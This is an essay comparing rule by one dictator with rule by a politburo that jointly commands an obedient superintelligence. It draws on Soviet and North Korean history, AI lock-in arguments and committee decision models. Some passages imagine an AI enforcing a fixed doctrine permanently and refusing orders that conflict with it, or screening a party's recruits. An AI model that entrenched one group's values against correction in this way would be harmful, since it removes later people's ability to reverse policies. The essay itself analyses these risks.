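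Nobody could have planned the 1953 amnesty in three weeks. Tikhonov traces it to a 1951 proposal by Stepan Mamulov, a deputy interior minister, to move 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile in remote regions, where they would keep working for the ministry. The plan would have saved the state 8 billion rubles a year. The head of the camps objected that it would disrupt construction projects and require a new penal code, and the ministry rejected it. The amnesty covered almost the same mix of offenders as Mamulov's proposal. People convicted of stealing public property made up 35 percent of his list and 33 percent of those released.

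Officials had therefore known for years that the camps cost more than they produced, and they acted as soon as Stalin died. It is less certain that Stalin himself had been stopping them. The ministry rejected the plan internally, perhaps because nobody dared to take it to him. Tikhonov thinks the ministry's own interests, not moral doubts, explain the amnesty.

Most political prisoners had to wait for release. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that more than a million political prisoners, nationalists and hardened criminals stayed in the camps, and that many of them revolted. A party commission that began work in 1954 freed several thousand political prisoners, but the party began to clear people's names faster only after Khrushchev's speech of February 1956, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*.

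In that speech, at a closed session of the party congress, Khrushchev described how Stalin had loyal communists tortured and shot. He put almost all the blame on Stalin. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that he led the attack largely to avoid becoming its target. He claimed that most Politburo members hadn't known enough to intervene, although several had signed execution lists. This let the party condemn the terror without condemning itself. The party still used force that November, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary.

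### Two attempts to remove Khrushchev

The failed attempt to remove Khrushchev in June 1957 was partly a fight over whether these changes would continue. Siegelbaum explains in *The Anti-Party Group* that Khrushchev had also just abolished most of the central industrial ministries and handed their work to 107 regional councils, which alarmed the men who ran the economy from Moscow. Seven of the 11 full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, wanted him out, but the Central Committee overruled them.

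This outcome may have depended on Khrushchev's allies as well as on the party using its own rules to protect a reform. Siegelbaum points out that Khrushchev had spent years appointing loyal men to the central and regional party offices. Deutscher (1957), a historian writing at the time, thought the army had decided the matter and that no group on the Central Committee dared to defy it.

The outcome also depended on a few people acting quickly. Khrushchev's opponents had arranged for Marshal Zhukov to be on army duties 65 kilometres away when they moved against him. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, argues from the party's transcripts that Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership, did most to rescue Khrushchev. Western reports from the period credited her with alerting Zhukov and calling Central Committee members to Moscow. Another ally, Anastas Mikoyan, later claimed the credit,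 and nobody took official minutes of the first four days. Getting the members to Moscow required telephones and aircraft. A superintelligence that ran both and obeyed Khrushchev's opponents could have kept the members at home.

Khrushchev gave the losers minor jobs. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and Malenkov ran a power station in Kazakhstan. Plotting against the leader was now much less dangerous than it had been under Stalin.

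In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea, criticised him for two days and made him resign. The head of the secret police was on their side. The Central Committee approved, and Khrushchev retired with a pension. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev was still exceptionally powerful and that his deputies had put up with his failures for years. They acted only when they feared that he meant to end their careers. His successors largely abandoned his reforms within a few years, according to the publisher's description of a book by his son, Sergei Khrushchev, but they didn't bring back mass terror.

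The party did correct itself, but only after Stalin died. It never removed Stalin, who had hundreds of thousands of people shot, but it did remove Khrushchev, who let his opponents live, as one would expect if leaders who kill their critics are harder to remove. The leadership was quickest to end the abuses that had threatened its own members or wasted its money. If a superintelligence had kept Stalin alive, the leadership might never have acted on Mamulov's list.

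### When power passes to a son

North Korea shows that a ruler's death can change little. In August 1956, six months after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, some of Kim Il-sung's colleagues tried to remove him at a Central Committee meeting. They failed, and he purged them. When he died in 1994, power went to his son Kim Jong-il, whom he had been preparing for about two decades. In 2014, a United Nations commission estimated that the country's political prison camps still held 80,000 to 120,000 people.

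Khrushchev could blame Stalin and claim to be going back to Lenin, but a son who inherits power from his father would weaken his own claim by blaming him. Parties that existed before their leader also tend to stop him from handing power to a son. Among 22 postwar autocracies where a son might have taken over from his father, a son did so in five of the seven where the ruler came before the party, but in only three of the 15 where the party came first.

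A dictator's son may still want change. Madan describes how Bashar al-Assad took over Syria in 2000 hoping to liberalise it, and released political prisoners, before men from his father's regime blocked him. It is hard to know how much Assad wanted reform, given what he did later. Rebels ended his family's rule when they took Damascus in December 2024, after 13 years of civil war.

### What lock-in would take

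In all these cases, people eventually died and others had to decide whether to carry on as before. Lukas Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could break this pattern by letting an institution pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is about what would be possible, and it depends on several conditions.

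The institution needs a record of its values that doesn't decay, which digital copies make fairly easy. Suppose an archive keeps nine copies, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, and restores them all every year to whatever most of them contain. The record would be lost only if a majority failed in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 80 million. Over a million years, the chance is still only about 1 percent. But this holds only if the copies fail independently, and an official who can edit all nine can change the record despite the yearly restoration.

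A record also needs somebody to interpret it, because no text covers every future case. AI systems that hold the values could interpret it. The institution could store these systems, or perhaps copies of its founders' minds, and restart them from the stored version whenever they began to drift. The interpreters would also have to carry out the values faithfully, which is the alignment this comparison assumes.

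Stopping a ruler from ageing would not be enough to keep him in power forever. His regime would also need protection from everyone else, which may be the hardest requirement. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. A single authoritarian state with rivals abroad would be less secure. If war, revolt or accident had a 1 percent chance of ending its regime each year, the regime would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk below one in a million.

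Holden Karnofsky's case that this could be the most important century in history relies partly on the stability of AI-run societies. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he treats lock-in as a weak point of that case, calling his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and he could cite only informal notes by Riedel in support. The later paper is much more thorough, but its conclusion still depends on technology that nobody has built. Even if the longest estimates are wrong, two hundred years of such a regime would be bad enough for the people living under it.

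### A living ruler, a dead one and a fixed doctrine

A ruler who never dies can still change his mind. Herd expects him to, and even those who doubt it should admit the possibility. If a ruler dies and his instructions remain in force, nobody can persuade him to change them, so they could be harder to reverse than his continued rule.

An aligned AI would follow a ruler's wishes after his death only if he had arranged it while alive. Otherwise, control would pass to whoever had access to the system, and his death would again give other people a chance to change course. An obedient AI has no ambitions of its own, so a ruler who named it as his heir would avoid the crown-prince problem, in which the chosen successor becomes a rival.

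A party could fix its doctrine in the same way, even as its members died and were replaced. Communist parties have usually changed their doctrine's content while keeping its name. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in the name of Leninism, and China's leaders adopted markets without giving up Marxism. They could do this because they interpreted the texts themselves. If an AI interpreted the doctrine as its authors had meant it and refused any order that conflicted with it, a kinder generation of leaders could take over the politburo and still be unable to release any prisoners. The AI could also advise the party on recruits and keep most such people from joining.

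### Which is easier to reverse

A party's bad choices are easier to reverse than those of a dictator who doesn't age, provided that the party's leaders still die, the survivors can change the AI's instructions, and no single member commands it. Suppose the party's leadership changes every ten years, and each new leadership has a 10 percent chance of ending a terrible policy. The chance that one of them ends it within a century is about 65 percent. If the ageless dictator has a 1 percent chance of changing his mind each decade, the chance that he ends it within a century is about 10 percent. These rates are guesses, but the party's advantage holds as long as new leaders are more likely than the dictator to reconsider.

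New leaders can also do harm by ending a good policy, as Khrushchev's successors did with some of his reforms, or by making the doctrine permanent. If each leadership had a 10 percent chance of ending the terrible policy while it was in force and a 5 percent chance of making the doctrine permanent, the policy would become permanent about one time in three.

The answer changes if the party has already fixed its doctrine and the AI enforces it. The dictator's rule would then be easier to reverse, because he could still change his orders, while the party's members could no longer change the doctrine. If he had also left permanent instructions and died, the two regimes would be about equally hard to reverse.

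If nobody has extended the ruler's life or made the AI's instructions permanent, history is a better guide. The dictator's regime is more likely to collapse when he dies, while the party is more likely to survive its leader's death and moderate its policies, as the Soviet party did after Stalin. A collapse would be far more dangerous than in the past because somebody would inherit the superintelligence, and past collapses after dictators' deaths mostly produced new dictators.

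A politburo could preserve some of the benefit of mortality by making every instruction to the AI lapse after ten years, or when the person who gave it dies, unless the current members vote to renew it. A ruler who expected to live forever would have little reason to agree. His colleagues might insist on this rule while they still could, particularly the younger ones, who could no longer expect to outlive him and would otherwise spend their careers under him.

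## One ruler's values against a committee's

If the members of a politburo keep joint command of a superintelligence, which is far from certain, they have to combine their wishes into one set of orders. If they want different things and compromise, the outcome should depend less on any one person's character than it would under a dictator. The more alike the members are, the smaller this difference should be, and committees don't always compromise.

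### Averaging

A scale can rank people by what they would do with an obedient superintelligence. People at the bottom would use it to make others suffer, people in the middle don't care about others either way, and people at the top would use it for everyone's benefit. Nobody's values fit exactly on one line, but the scale is enough to show how averaging works.

Let s be the standard deviation of positions on this scale among the people who might plausibly rule. A dictator is a single draw from that group. If n people share command and the AI acts on the average of their positions, the variance of that average is:

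s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Here r is the correlation between the members' positions. At 0, knowing one member's position doesn't help predict the others', and at 1 they all hold the same position. The formula comes from adding the n variances, each equal to s², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², then dividing by n².

If the values of seven members are uncorrelated, the variance is s²/7, so the standard deviation is 62 percent smaller than for a single ruler. If the correlation between members is 0.6, the standard deviation is only 19 percent smaller. The table gives the reduction for other committees, including one with 24 members, the size of the Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022.

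| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 7 | 62% | 37% | 19% |
| 24 | 80% | 43% | 21% |

Three committee members whose values are uncorrelated narrow the range of outcomes about twice as much as 24 members whose values have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, even an infinitely large committee would reduce the standard deviation by only 23 percent compared with a single ruler, because whatever the members have in common doesn't average out.

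Nobody has measured r for a politburo, but it is probably well above zero, because the members have studied the same doctrine and often owe their careers to the same patrons. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several democracies in a coalition are unlikely to all become authoritarian. Separate countries have their own courts, armies and voters, so their failures are more independent than those of seven men in one party.

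### When one person chooses the rest

A leader who appoints his own colleagues makes them more alike. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models this for organisations in general. Managers in the model are either good or bad at choosing people, and each generation appoints the next. In a decentralised organisation each manager picks his own successor, while in a centralised one the boss picks all the successors.

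Suppose a good manager picks a good successor 90 percent of the time and a bad manager does so 30 percent of the time. In the long run, 75 percent of managers are good under either arrangement. The table shows the chances for an organisation with two managers.

| | Each picks his own successor | The boss picks both |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 56% | 63% |
| One good, one bad | 38% | 24% |
| Both bad | 6% | 13% |

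The average is the same, but centralisation doubles the chance that both managers are bad. In this model, the correlation between people chosen by the same boss is the square of the difference between the two success rates, here 0.6², or 0.36. A committee of seven with that correlation would narrow the range of outcomes by 33 percent, about half as much as seven unrelated members would.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) applies the same idea to governments. Sah compares a society to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who work independently. With fewer managers, the expected return is the same but the fortune fluctuates more. Among governments, the difference in variability is largest between an absolute dictatorship and a system that spreads authority widely. A highly centralised state can therefore get a ruler as successful as Lee Kuan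 Yew or as disastrous as Idi Amin. Sah claims only that dictatorships should vary more, not that real dictatorships and democracies perform equally well on average.

One argument for concentrating power is that a country with only a few rulers to choose can choose them more carefully. For two thousand years, imperial China examined candidates for its small bureaucracy, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass whatever test a state sets, and that nobody can foresee which qualities the state will need next. His second point seems particularly strong for a superintelligence, since nobody has ever commanded one. A larger group is more likely to include someone with the right qualities by luck, but that person still has to persuade the others.

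### The chance of malevolent control

The risk that a malevolent person gets his way depends on the decision rule, so averages are less useful for estimating it. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a single ruler has a 5 percent chance of being malevolent. If seven independent members decide by majority, at least four have to be malevolent, which has about a 0.02 percent chance. If any member can command the AI alone, one malevolent member is enough, and the chance rises to about 30 percent.

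The majority figure depends heavily on the members being independent of one another. Suppose instead that a leader appoints all seven members and doesn't vote himself. The leader again has a 5 percent chance of being malevolent. A malevolent leader appoints malevolent members half the time, and other leaders do so about 2.6 percent of the time, so the overall rate among members is still 5 percent.

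| Who can give a major order | Seven independent members | Seven members chosen by one leader |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 30% | 21% |
| A majority | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| All seven together | Under one in a billion | 0.04% |

The chance of a malevolent majority is now more than a hundred times higher, though still half the risk from a single ruler. If the leader takes one of the seven seats, the chance rises to 3.3 percent. But when any member can act alone, his choice of colleagues reduces the risk, because a committee with one malevolent member is then as dangerous as a committee with seven, and his choice concentrates the malevolent people in fewer committees.

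Unanimity nearly eliminates the risk of a malevolent order, but it also gives every member a veto. With seven independent members, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one is malevolent. He couldn't order a massacre on his own, but he could refuse to close the prison camps, or demand major concessions in exchange for his consent.

Majority rule also stops helping if most of the possible members want the same terrible thing. If 20 percent of them want it, the chance that a majority of seven independently chosen members wants it is only 3.3 percent. If 50 percent want it, the risk is the same with a committee as with a single ruler. If 60 percent of the candidates for a fanatical party's politburo wanted its enemies punished forever, the probability would be 60 percent for a ruler chosen at random and 71 percent for a majority of the committee.

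### How many members should have to agree

People can also approve a bad order because they misjudge it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many committee members should have to approve a project, assuming that they have the same values and differ only in judgement. Suppose each of seven members approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

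| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 7 | 21% | Under 0.1% |

A single ruler with the same judgement would accept 80 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the bad ones, so a majority vote accepts more good proposals and fewer bad ones. Requiring more approvals blocks more proposals of both kinds. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring more than a majority is best if losses from bad proposals outweigh gains from good ones and if members are more likely to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one.

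A terrible order to a superintelligence could do far more harm than most good orders do good, and frightened members are likely to approve what the leader wants. For both reasons, a politburo should probably require more than four votes out of seven to begin a mass arrest. Ending one should take fewer votes, because wrongly refusing to end it does more harm than wrongly agreeing to. A charter could require six votes to imprison a group of people and only two to release them.

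*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier paper by Sah and Stiglitz (1984), favours looser rules. They thought the conditions in which organisations do better by letting any one unit approve a project were more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. This makes sense for investments, where a firm that backs a bad one loses a limited amount of money, but not for a politburo whose members could each order an irreversible atrocity.

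The gain from pooling judgement might also shrink once an aligned superintelligence advises the members. If it can accurately tell each of them what an order will do, most of their remaining disagreements will be about what they want, and a model that assumes shared values will no longer help.

### Votes, bargains and agendas

If the members vote on a position along the scale and each prefers positions closer to his own, the middle member's position beats every alternative, so even a simple vote differs from an average. For seven independent members whose positions follow a bell curve, the middle position has a standard deviation about 54 percent smaller than a single ruler's, compared with 62 percent for the average. However, a single extreme member can hardly move the middle position, while he can move an average a long way.

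Politburo members bargain as well as vote, so power and threats affect what they decide. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the result of any bargain depends on how power is distributed and on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose two members are dividing 100 units of the AI's capacity. If they fail to agree, the one who controls the army gets 60, the other gets 10, and the conflict wastes 30. If they agree and split the 30 they save equally, they get 75 and 25, so the one who controls the army gets three times as much without using force.

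*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that agents with different values may expect to gain more from compromising than from competing for total control. If one member of a politburo wants palaces, another wants to explore space and a third wants to restore the country's forests, a superintelligence could give all three most of what they want.

Members who don't care about other people may agree to help them in exchange for little. Forethought suggests that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it takes few resources, the few who do care could bargain for large improvements. In the same way, one compassionate member of a politburo might get every prisoner in the country freed by giving his indifferent colleagues something they want more.

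A cruel member could win votes for the prisoners' suffering in the same way. Suppose each of seven members wants revenge on a different group and doesn't care about the other six groups. If they voted on each act of revenge separately, a small bribe or a slight distaste for the trouble would be enough to defeat each one by six votes to one. If they trade votes, all seven groups suffer, whereas any one of the members would have persecuted only one group as dictator. The bargain can work even if every member is self-interested and none is unusually cruel.

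Caring about other people can also be a weakness. Forethought describes someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extract resources from a person who loves them. A politburo member who cared about prisoners could be extorted the same way, and would probably be less willing to make such threats himself. He could give away most of his share even if his colleagues never carried out a threat.

The person who decides what the committee votes on has another advantage. Suppose a policy can range from 0 to 10 in harshness and the seven members prefer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, an average of about 4.3. The current policy is 0, and only the member who prefers 9 can make a proposal, which the others must accept or reject. He proposes 7.9. The member at 4 accepts, because 7.9 is 3.9 away from what he wants and 0 is 4 away. The members at 5 and 6 also accept, so the proposal passes four to three.

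The result is much closer to one member's wishes than to the committee's average. His advantage depends on the current policy being bad for the others. If that policy were already at 4, he couldn't move it, because the members at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would reject anything harsher. A general secretary who controls the agenda therefore has the most influence in a crisis, when his colleagues are desperate to replace a failing policy. To prevent this, the AI would have to accept proposals from every member and put amendments to a vote.

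### What discussion does to a group

Discussion often makes committee members' views more extreme rather than more moderate. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reviews evidence that people who discuss a question tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which is called group polarisation. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group judges how likely a product is to reach a sales target, on a scale from 0 to 8. If the middle answer before the discussion is 6, the group will usually settle on 7, and if it is 3, the group will usually settle on 2.

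Sunstein gives two main causes. People who lean the same way know more arguments for their own side, so each hears new reasons to go further. They also want the others to think well of them, so they adjust what they say to fit in.

Polarisation makes a committee's members more alike but increases the differences between committees, because each committee moves further in the direction it already leans, whether towards cruelty or kindness. This could easily cancel the benefit of averaging. If seven members' values have a correlation of 0.6, discussion would only have to push the committee's position 23 percent further from indifference to make outcomes vary as much as they would under a single ruler. If their values were uncorrelated, the position would have to end up more than two and a half times as far from indifference as it started.

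The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for a different problem, in which members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve its unity. Suppose four members of a politburo are at −1 on the scale and three are at +1, so that their average is about −0.14, close to indifference. If the three say nothing, the committee acts as if everyone were at −1.

People can give in to a group even when they have the answer in front of them. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, which Sunstein describes, each subject had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Subjects were wrong less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary circumstances, but 36.8 percent of the time when everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. Members of Stalin's Central Committee risked being shot, while Asch's subjects risked only embarrassment.

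*Deliberative Distortions?* distinguishes polarisation from two other effects of discussion: everyone may converge on the same attitude, or the group may move towards the attitudes of its more socially advantaged members. In a politburo, the most advantaged member is usually the leader. If everyone moves towards him, the committee's decisions may reflect only his values, even though all seven members vote.

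Polarisation isn't inevitable. The political scientist James Fishkin brings together varied groups of citizens and gives them briefings that argue each side, and these groups don't systematically polarise. Sunstein concludes that groups work best when they include people who disagree and can argue well. An aligned superintelligence could write excellent briefings for both sides of any question, but it can't provide a politburo with members who disagree.

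### How many rulers would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, asks how many people should hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It judges the answer by how much of the best possible future they would achieve. In its main model, there are three types of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for everyone's sake, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings.
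- Rivals also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty space that nobody ever touches.
- Easygoers would be happy with a pleasant society in our own galaxy and don't much mind what happens elsewhere.

The model is an auction of the universe's resources. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and leave the rest to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, or roughly none of it if there are no bodhisattvas.

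Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A group's expected score is then half the chance that it contains at least one person of either type.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

A politburo of seven scores seven times as high as a dictator, but both scores are very low. The 376 people whom the Chinese Communist Party named to its Central Committee in 2022 would together score only about 0.04, even if they were as varied as humanity in general.

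A bigger group is also more likely to include someone very dangerous. Forethought adds a fourth type, the destroyer, who wants to ruin the universe's resources, or is reckless enough to risk it, and could do so alone. Forethought thinks it unlikely that anyone could do this alone. If someone could, each extra powerholder helps until there are about 10,000. Beyond that, the risk of adding a destroyer outweighs the chance of adding a bodhisattva. Taking its models together, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between about 10,000 and 1,000,000.

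One argument for larger groups is that they can fund goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each ruler values a unit of spending on his own favourite project at 1 and a unit spent on ending poverty at 0.2. A dictator spends everything on his own project. If seven rulers agree to contribute a unit each, each gives up 1 and gets 7 × 0.2, or 1.4, so they all gain. If they valued ending poverty at 0.1, each would get back only 0.7, so they wouldn't make the deal. In general, n rulers will pay for a shared good only if each values spending on it at least 1/n as much as spending on his own project. Forethought thinks these values could be anywhere from 1 down to one in a million, so it sees benefits from adding powerholders up to about a million.

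A committee's clearest advantage over a dictator is in how rulers reflect on their values. Forethought thinks equals who disagree could challenge one another in ways a dictator's dependants wouldn't dare. It thinks most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to somewhere between 10 and 100. A superintelligence could offer a dictator the same arguments, as Herd hopes, but he could tell it to stop more easily than a committee member could silence a colleague who shares command.

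The benefit disappears if the rulers retreat into separate circles of friends and flattering AIs, and it is small if they already agree. Forethought says that a dictator and his close advisers, for example, may reflect no better than one person, and suggests that two such groups with different ideologies would do better. A politburo that included members of an opposing faction could therefore gain more from discussion than a larger one whose members all owed their seats to the general secretary.

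The model's estimates are rough, and Forethought thinks bodhisattvas could be as common as 1 person in 4 or as rare as 1 in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a quarter of the population, a dictator would score 0.25 and a committee of seven would score almost 0.5, which is the most any group could expect, even one of a million powerholders. The model assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people, which is least realistic for small groups, since their members tend to seize power together and have similar backgrounds. It also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of power grabs to select bad people. Forethought thinks that accounting for everything it left out would raise the best number of powerholders above its models' range.

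The scale is also of limited use for choosing between a dictator and a party, because it runs from zero to the best possible future and has no negative numbers. A contented Earth with empty galaxies around it would score close to zero, and so would an Earth on which a sadist tortured millions of people. The low scores for a dictator and a politburo show that both would probably waste most of the universe, if the model is right, but they don't show which would be crueller.

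### Whether less variation is better

A committee that averages its members' values makes both the worst and the best outcomes less likely. Suppose a dictator has a 10 percent chance of being terrible, a 10 percent chance of being wonderful and an 80 percent chance of being mediocre, while a committee is always mediocre. If mediocre rule is worth 0, terrible rule −100 and wonderful rule +100, both have an expected value of 0. If terrible rule is worth −1,000 instead, the dictator's expected value falls to −90 and the committee is better. If wonderful rule is worth +1,000 and terrible rule −100, the dictator's expected value is +90 and the dictator is better.

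Sah and Stiglitz make the same point about firms. The varied results of a centralised firm lower its expected output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raise it if each adds more. An owner who dislikes risk has a further reason to prefer the decentralised firm.

There are good reasons to think the worst outcomes matter more than the best ones in this case. Many people think extreme suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good. Sah adds that one bad dictator can damage a society so badly that it performs poorly for many years, even under better rulers. With a superintelligence, such a dictator might also prevent a better ruler from ever replacing him. A wonderful ruler could make his achievements permanent too, but most people would probably refuse an even chance of permanent paradise or permanent torture.

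People who think the future's value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to the right goals have more reason to want variation. On that view, a future in which a good ruler uses every galaxy well is far better than a comfortable, mediocre one. A discussion of an 80,000 Hours profile, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, mentions both a hope like Herd's, that reflection would lead any dictator to the good, and the opposing argument that a single dictator might be so idiosyncratic that most of the future's value is lost.

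If rulers are drawn at random from the same population, good people will hold the same share of power on average whether one person rules or several do. A smaller group is more likely to have no good members, but also more likely to have mostly good ones. Sharing power helps if a good person's share of the good achieved can be larger than his share of the power. Suppose a good person with a seventh of the power can trade with the others to achieve 40 percent of what he could do with all of it. A single ruler with a one in seven chance of being good achieves 14 percent on average, while a committee of seven with exactly one good member achieves 40 percent.

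But the same is true of a sadist. If a seventh of the power got him 40 percent of the cruelty he wanted, a committee with one sadist would produce nearly three times as much cruelty on average as a single ruler with a one in seven chance of being a sadist. A committee would therefore do best if its members could trade for nearly anything except cruelty. A majority that banned torture would achieve this, although Forethought warns that majorities can also ban things that they only mildly dislike and that minorities value highly.

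A committee can't make up for a bad average. Suppose the people who reach the top of a party average −1, one standard deviation below indifference at 0, and anyone below −2 would use the AI to do something monstrous. A single ruler drawn from this group has about a 16 percent chance of being below −2. Sharing command among seven members with unrelated values would cut that chance to 0.4 percent, but if their values had a correlation of 0.6, it would only fall to 11 percent. The single ruler also has a 16 percent chance of being above 0 and wishing people well. The seven unrelated members have only a 0.4 percent chance of this, so they would almost certainly treat people badly without being monstrous. If the party instead promoted people who were indifferent on average, a single ruler's chance of being below −2 would fall to 2.3 percent, a much bigger improvement than adding six colleagues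 who think much like the ruler.
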